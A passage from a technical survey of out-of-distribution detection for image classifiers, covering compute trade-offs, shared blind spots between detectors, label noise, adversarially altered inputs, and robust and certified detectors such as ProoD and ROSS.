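The separate detector is cheaper at first, but it adds 1.8 billion multiply-adds for every input it checks. The integrated detector catches up after N inputs, where

$$N = \frac{\text{difference in training cost}}{D} \approx 980 \text{ million}$$

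A camera that takes one picture a second would reach that number in 31 years, and an online service that handles ten million images a day would reach it in 98 days.

If the team can fine-tune the classifier instead of retraining it in full, ten epochs would take about 0.3 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds. That is less than training the separate detector, so integration would use less compute from the start. However, brief fine-tuning often worked poorly on ImageNet in OpenOOD. An integrated method that needs ten trial runs to find good settings also takes ten times as much compute to train.

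Training a new classifier with an integrated loss may take very little extra computation. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* estimates that its loss adds 9% to 10% to the computation for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and under 1% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet estimate looks too high because it compares the extra work with the computation for training on one image. The extra work involves only the classifier's final weights, so a program can do it once per batch. With 256 images in a batch, the overhead would be about 0.04%.

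Macêdo and Ludermir point out that methods using outlier data need twice the graphics memory during training. They also argue that a better training loss is worth the effort because a deployed system may run millions of times, so the delay from slow predictions adds up. This is a good argument against ODIN, but not against the energy score or ReAct, which add almost no time to each prediction.

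## Shared blind spots and deliberate evasion

A detector with good average performance can still miss whole groups of inputs. Adding a second detector helps only if it catches inputs the first one misses, and an attacker may look for inputs that get past both. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors have blind spots that tuning can't remove, because these detectors don't measure whether an input is OOD.

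### Why a classifier can overlook a new class

A distance-based score detects unusual features, and a logit-based score mostly detects uncertainty about which known class to choose. Both scores can miss an unknown input that has familiar features and clearly fits one known class better than the others. Such inputs can occur because training only rewards features that separate the known classes from each other.

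Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur alone, and dogs also have fur. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

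Familiar images can also produce uncertain predictions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so it is reasonable for the network to split its probability among them. Logit-based scores distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the usual 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The softmax score's average FPR95 (counting ID as positive) was 66.5% across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. The largest DINOv2 model did better than most but still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images with the softmax score and 45% with the maximum logit.

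A test on text is less convincing because its supposedly out-of-distribution inputs are in-distribution by the definition used here. The researchers gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. FPR95 was about 95%, no better than guessing, but the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model should accept them.

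### How much information the features hold

A detector may perform poorly because the features lack the necessary information or because the score doesn't use it. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same datasets. A real detector doesn't get to train on examples of the OOD data it will face, so they treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as an error that no feature-based method can avoid.

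With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD as the out-of-distribution data, this error shrank slowly as networks grew. It was still over 5% for ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 model.

This error may not be irreducible, since a nonlinear oracle might separate the same features better, and earlier layers may hold information that the final features have lost. The oracle's results could also be too optimistic, because it is trained and tested on the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang found that linear rules fitted this way partly learn what a particular dataset looks like.

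An error of 5% also means that most of the information is there, but knowing which part of it to use is harder. The researchers used the OOD images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so an operator who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs will appear can't make this choice in advance.

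### Outlier classes and density models

A classifier with an extra output for "anything else" learns what to reject only from the outliers in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

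The experiment used only two outlier classes, and detection improved with more classes in the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and skin conditions. The experiment illustrates how an outlier class fails, but it is weak evidence of how often a large and varied collection would fail.

The objection to density models is that they estimate the wrong quantity. A detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

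$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A density model trained on ID inputs doesn't estimate the density of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, where ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives −2 and 2 the same density. Yet if ID and OOD inputs are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be ID than OOD, while 2 is about seven times more likely to be OOD than ID.

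The perfect density model has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model with its mean far below zero fits the in-distribution data very poorly, but it assigns higher density to low values than to high ones and reaches 92.1%, the highest possible AUROC. Improving a density model can therefore make it a worse detector, a problem separate from the failures of likelihood on images of house numbers.

What counts as OOD also depends on the user's purpose. Suppose a training set has as many dogs as cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to ten. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times rarer than a typical cat, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect other animals.

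### Catching errors instead of OOD inputs

Despite these weaknesses, most detectors do much better than chance, as the OpenOOD results show. A network that separates ten or 1,000 classes has to learn many more features than one that separates three, and some of those features also help detect unknown classes. But the critique shows that this isn't guaranteed. A network can do well on average and still barely detect a particular class, such as the dogs.

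Another reply is that detecting OOD inputs may be the wrong goal. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should reject the inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong, whatever distribution they come from. They call these "out-of-model-scope" inputs.

The two goals can conflict. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 93.7% on ordinary images and 80.4% on images brightened by a factor of two. Suppose it receives 10,000 of each, and a detector rejects every brightened image as OOD and accepts every ordinary one. The system loses 8,040 correct answers on the brightened images and still gives 630 wrong answers on the ordinary ones. If the OOD images came from new classes instead, rejecting them would lose no correct answers, but the 630 errors would remain.

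Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. They conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the best monitor for catching errors. Monitors worked better when the researchers fitted them only on correctly classified training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based landing, also distinguishes detecting OOD inputs from catching errors.

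Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also define the goal by what the deployed classifier gets wrong. They found that the softmax score often beat more advanced methods at catching mistakes on known classes, though a different score could be best for new classes. Low confidence in a confusing picture is often useful for catching the classifier's mistakes, although the critique by Li and colleagues counts it as a failure.

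Even after changing the goal, the softmax score doesn't detect confident mistakes. If the network confidently labels a dog as a truck, that label is a mistake by either standard.

### When two detectors miss the same inputs

If a network trained on cats gives out-of-distribution dogs nearly the same features as cats, every score computed from those features will separate them poorly. A separate detector might flag the dogs, provided it fails on different inputs than the network does.

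Suppose a system receives 1,000 OOD inputs and rejects an input if either of two detectors flags it. Each detector misses 200 of the 1,000. If their misses are independent, the second detector misses 20% of the 200 inputs that the first misses, so the system misses 40. If both detectors miss exactly the same inputs, the system misses 200.

Even detectors with nothing in common are unlikely to be fully independent, because some inputs are hard for any detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of the easy half of 1,000 OOD inputs and 38% of the hard half, which again makes 200 misses each. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both will miss about 72 of the same inputs, compared with 40 under full independence.

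The second detector also adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of ID inputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject almost 10%. To bring the total back to 5%, each can reject only about 2.5%, so each will miss more OOD inputs, say 280. The combined result then depends on how much the misses overlap:

| Overlap between the misses | OOD inputs missed by both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 78 |
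| Half of each detector's misses are shared | 140 |
| All are shared | 280 |

A single detector with a 5% false-alarm rate missed 200, so the pair in the last row is worse than either detector alone.

A classifier and a separate detector miss more of the same inputs when they share training data or features. Two models trained on the same outliers will probably both miss kinds of input absent from that set. A detector that takes the classifier's features as input, as OpenGAN's discriminator does, can't detect differences that those features don't capture. The same problem arises if a team builds its classifier and detector on the same frozen DINOv2 model.

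Combining detectors has had mixed results. Li and colleagues put a network's softmax score and Mahalanobis score on the same scale and added them. This improved detection of textures for some networks but didn't clearly help on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined a separate discriminator with the classifier's confidence, which lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but raised it on CIFAR-100. We can't tell from those averages whether the two models missed the same images.

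A team can check for shared blind spots by counting the validation outliers that each detector misses and those that both miss. If each misses 20% and both miss 15%, the second detector contributes little. Each kind of outlier should be counted separately, because two detectors can complement each other on sensor faults and still miss the same new species.

The classifiers in an ensemble don't necessarily make independent predictions either. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network best fits the data, and Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. If the classifiers are trained on enough pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, they may all give a cat the same wrong label.

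### Wrong labels in the training data

Mistakes in the class labels can harm the classifier and its detector at the same time. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 post-hoc scores on 396 classifiers. The researchers trained three architectures on each of 22 sets of labels, repeated each combination three times, and saved two versions from each run. Some label sets were correct, some had real human mistakes, and some had simulated ones.

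When 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all the classifiers and scores fell by more than 5%. The table shows results for three of the scores, using labels from human annotators. Each result comes from the best-performing network and run, so a typical classifier would do worse.

| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Softmax score | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
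| None | 91.3% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| 9% | 85.2% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| 17% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| 40% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 88.6% |

A classifier trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes on familiar images, and most scores don't reliably separate these mistakes from OOD inputs. The softmax score's median AUROC for this task was about 50%. Of the 20 scores, only GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis score reached 60%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that distance-based scores do better because they depend more on how the training images look and less on the class the network predicts. However, GRAM often did worse than guessing on the two architectures other than ResNet-18.

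The study covered only post-hoc scores. A separate detector trained without class labels, such as an autoencoder, can't learn from wrong labels. This is a good reason to expect it to make different mistakes from the classifier, though it could still be a worse detector overall.

### Inputs altered to deceive

An attacker can also cause errors deliberately, by making small changes to an OOD input so that the detector accepts it or to an ID input so that the detector rejects it.

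An early defence built the detector into the classifier. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) altered training images to fool an ordinary network, then trained a new network to put such images in an extra outlier class. On handwritten digits, the new network detected about 99.9% of images altered by a method that changes the whole picture, and 84% of those altered by one that changes fewer pixels. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

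The outlier class worked less well on Android malware. It didn't stop the attack, but it raised the average number of features the attacker had to change in a program from 2.3 to 5.8.

Results also depended on which alterations the network had trained on. After training on the method that changes fewer pixels, it caught 97% of images altered at a moderate strength by the method that changes the whole picture, but it caught only 10% when trained on the whole-picture method and tested on the other. According to a footnote in the paper, later attacks that need more computation defeated the defence.

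Many later detectors, both integrated and separate, also failed against attackers who knew how they worked. The detectors' designers had often tested them on a fixed set of altered images, which shows whether a detector recognises known alterations but not whether someone who has studied it can evade it.

### Why detecting altered inputs is almost as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting an altered image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly. The proof concerns a classifier that can also reject inputs. Such a classifier is defined as robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x.

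Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given an input that may have been altered by up to ε/2, it works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered image x is within range and the original system accepts it. The label is also correct. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, which is within ε/2 of x. The input found is therefore within ε of x, where the original system correctly labels everything it accepts.

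If ε is 8, for example, and an attacker moves an image by 4, the search covers another 4 in every direction, so it can reach points up to 8 from the original image.

The search would take too long with a real neural network to be a practical way to build a classifier. It is useful for checking published claims, because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computation does. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the results are probably wrong.

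Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. The 12 also include the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. The latter's claimed robust accuracy was at least 81%, while the best classifier at half the distance had 59%. Failing the check doesn't prove a claim false, but several of these detectors were later broken.

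The proof covers only altered images of known classes, so it leaves open whether a detector can reliably reject altered images of unknown objects, for which no label would be correct.

### A certified discriminator beside the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, address altered outliers with a design called ProoD. It trains a small discriminator separately, then combines its estimate with the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier:

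$$p(y \mid x) = p(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, i) + \frac{1 - p(i \mid x)}{K}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the score $s_3$ from the section on outlier data. Since $p(y \mid x, i)$ can't exceed 1, the final confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,p(i \mid x)$$

Suppose there are ten classes, and the discriminator provably assigns a $p(i \mid x)$ of at most 0.2 to every slightly altered version of an outlier. The final confidence then can't exceed 28%, even if the attacker completely fools the classifier.

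The proof comes from interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b and an attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on $p(i \mid x)$. Training lowers that limit for outliers and uses the ordinary loss for ID images.

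The ranges tend to become too wide to be useful in deep networks. An earlier certified design, GOOD, put classification and detection in one fairly shallow network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 87%. In ProoD, only the discriminator has to be shallow, and the classifier can have any architecture. The discriminator has five layers, not counting pooling layers, and a size of 11 MB. Meinke and colleagues train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined probabilities while the discriminator's weights stay fixed. A team could also combine the discriminator with an independently trained classifier, but the guarantees would be weaker.

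The table compares ProoD with ordinary outlier exposure. The attacker can change each pixel of an OOD image by up to 1% of the pixel's full range. The last column gives a proven minimum for ProoD.

| ID data | OOD data | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
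| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.3% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Nine groups of ImageNet animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ProoD's protection barely reduced accuracy, which was 94.99% compared with 95.01% for the ordinary classifier. ProoD also corrects the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. As an input is multiplied by increasingly large numbers, ProoD's class probabilities all approach 1/K, under a condition that held in every case the researchers checked.

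The guarantees are modest. A guaranteed AUROC of 53% against the worst possible changes is far better than zero but close to chance. Where the guarantee is 20%, altered house numbers could outrank ordinary CIFAR-100 images four times out of five. The discriminator alone has a higher guarantee on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as ID, 65.6%, but its ordinary AUROC is only 72.6%. No method tested, including ProoD, has a useful guarantee on FPR95, which matters more to an operator with a fixed threshold. ProoD also doesn't protect ID images from changes meant to get them rejected or misclassified.

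Meinke and colleagues also retested two integrated defences, ATOM and ACET, and found both much less robust than earlier work had claimed. After retraining on CIFAR-100, ATOM resisted the attacks fairly well, but its accuracy was only 68%, compared with 77% for an ordinary classifier.

### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods still build robustness into the classifier. *HALO* (2025) extends a training method for robust classification so that one network learns both to classify and to detect outliers under attack. It adds a loss term that improves the balance between performance on altered and unaltered inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also trains on altered images, and uses a method designed to make the network's loss change less abruptly. Both require retraining the classifier.

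Post-hoc methods instead use the stability of a score, which may be lower for unfamiliar inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small changes to an image tend to shift the score more if the image is OOD. Its method, PRO, changes the image to lower the score, so that OOD scores fall more than ID scores. ODIN changes the image to raise the score.

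Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that methods of this kind resist attacks in one direction but not the other. PRO and ODIN can each withstand either attempts to raise a score or attempts to lower it. Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to make many copies of an image and scores each copy. It then combines the median score m with σ, the median distance of the scores from m:

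$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(c, m) + \max(0,\, m - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

The cut-off c is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose c is 2, λ is 0.5, and two images each have a median of 3. If σ is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, their final scores are 8 and 4. Images with a median below c get no bonus, because some far-OOD images have stable but low scores.

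Under attack, ROSS had an AUROC up to 40 points higher than earlier methods. Adding more noise improves resistance to attacks but can worsen detection on unaltered images. ROSS leaves the classifier unchanged, but running it on 25 noisy copies of an image takes more computation than most separate detectors would add. Its results also come from particular attacks, so they may not hold against a better attack, whereas ProoD's lower figures are guaranteed to.
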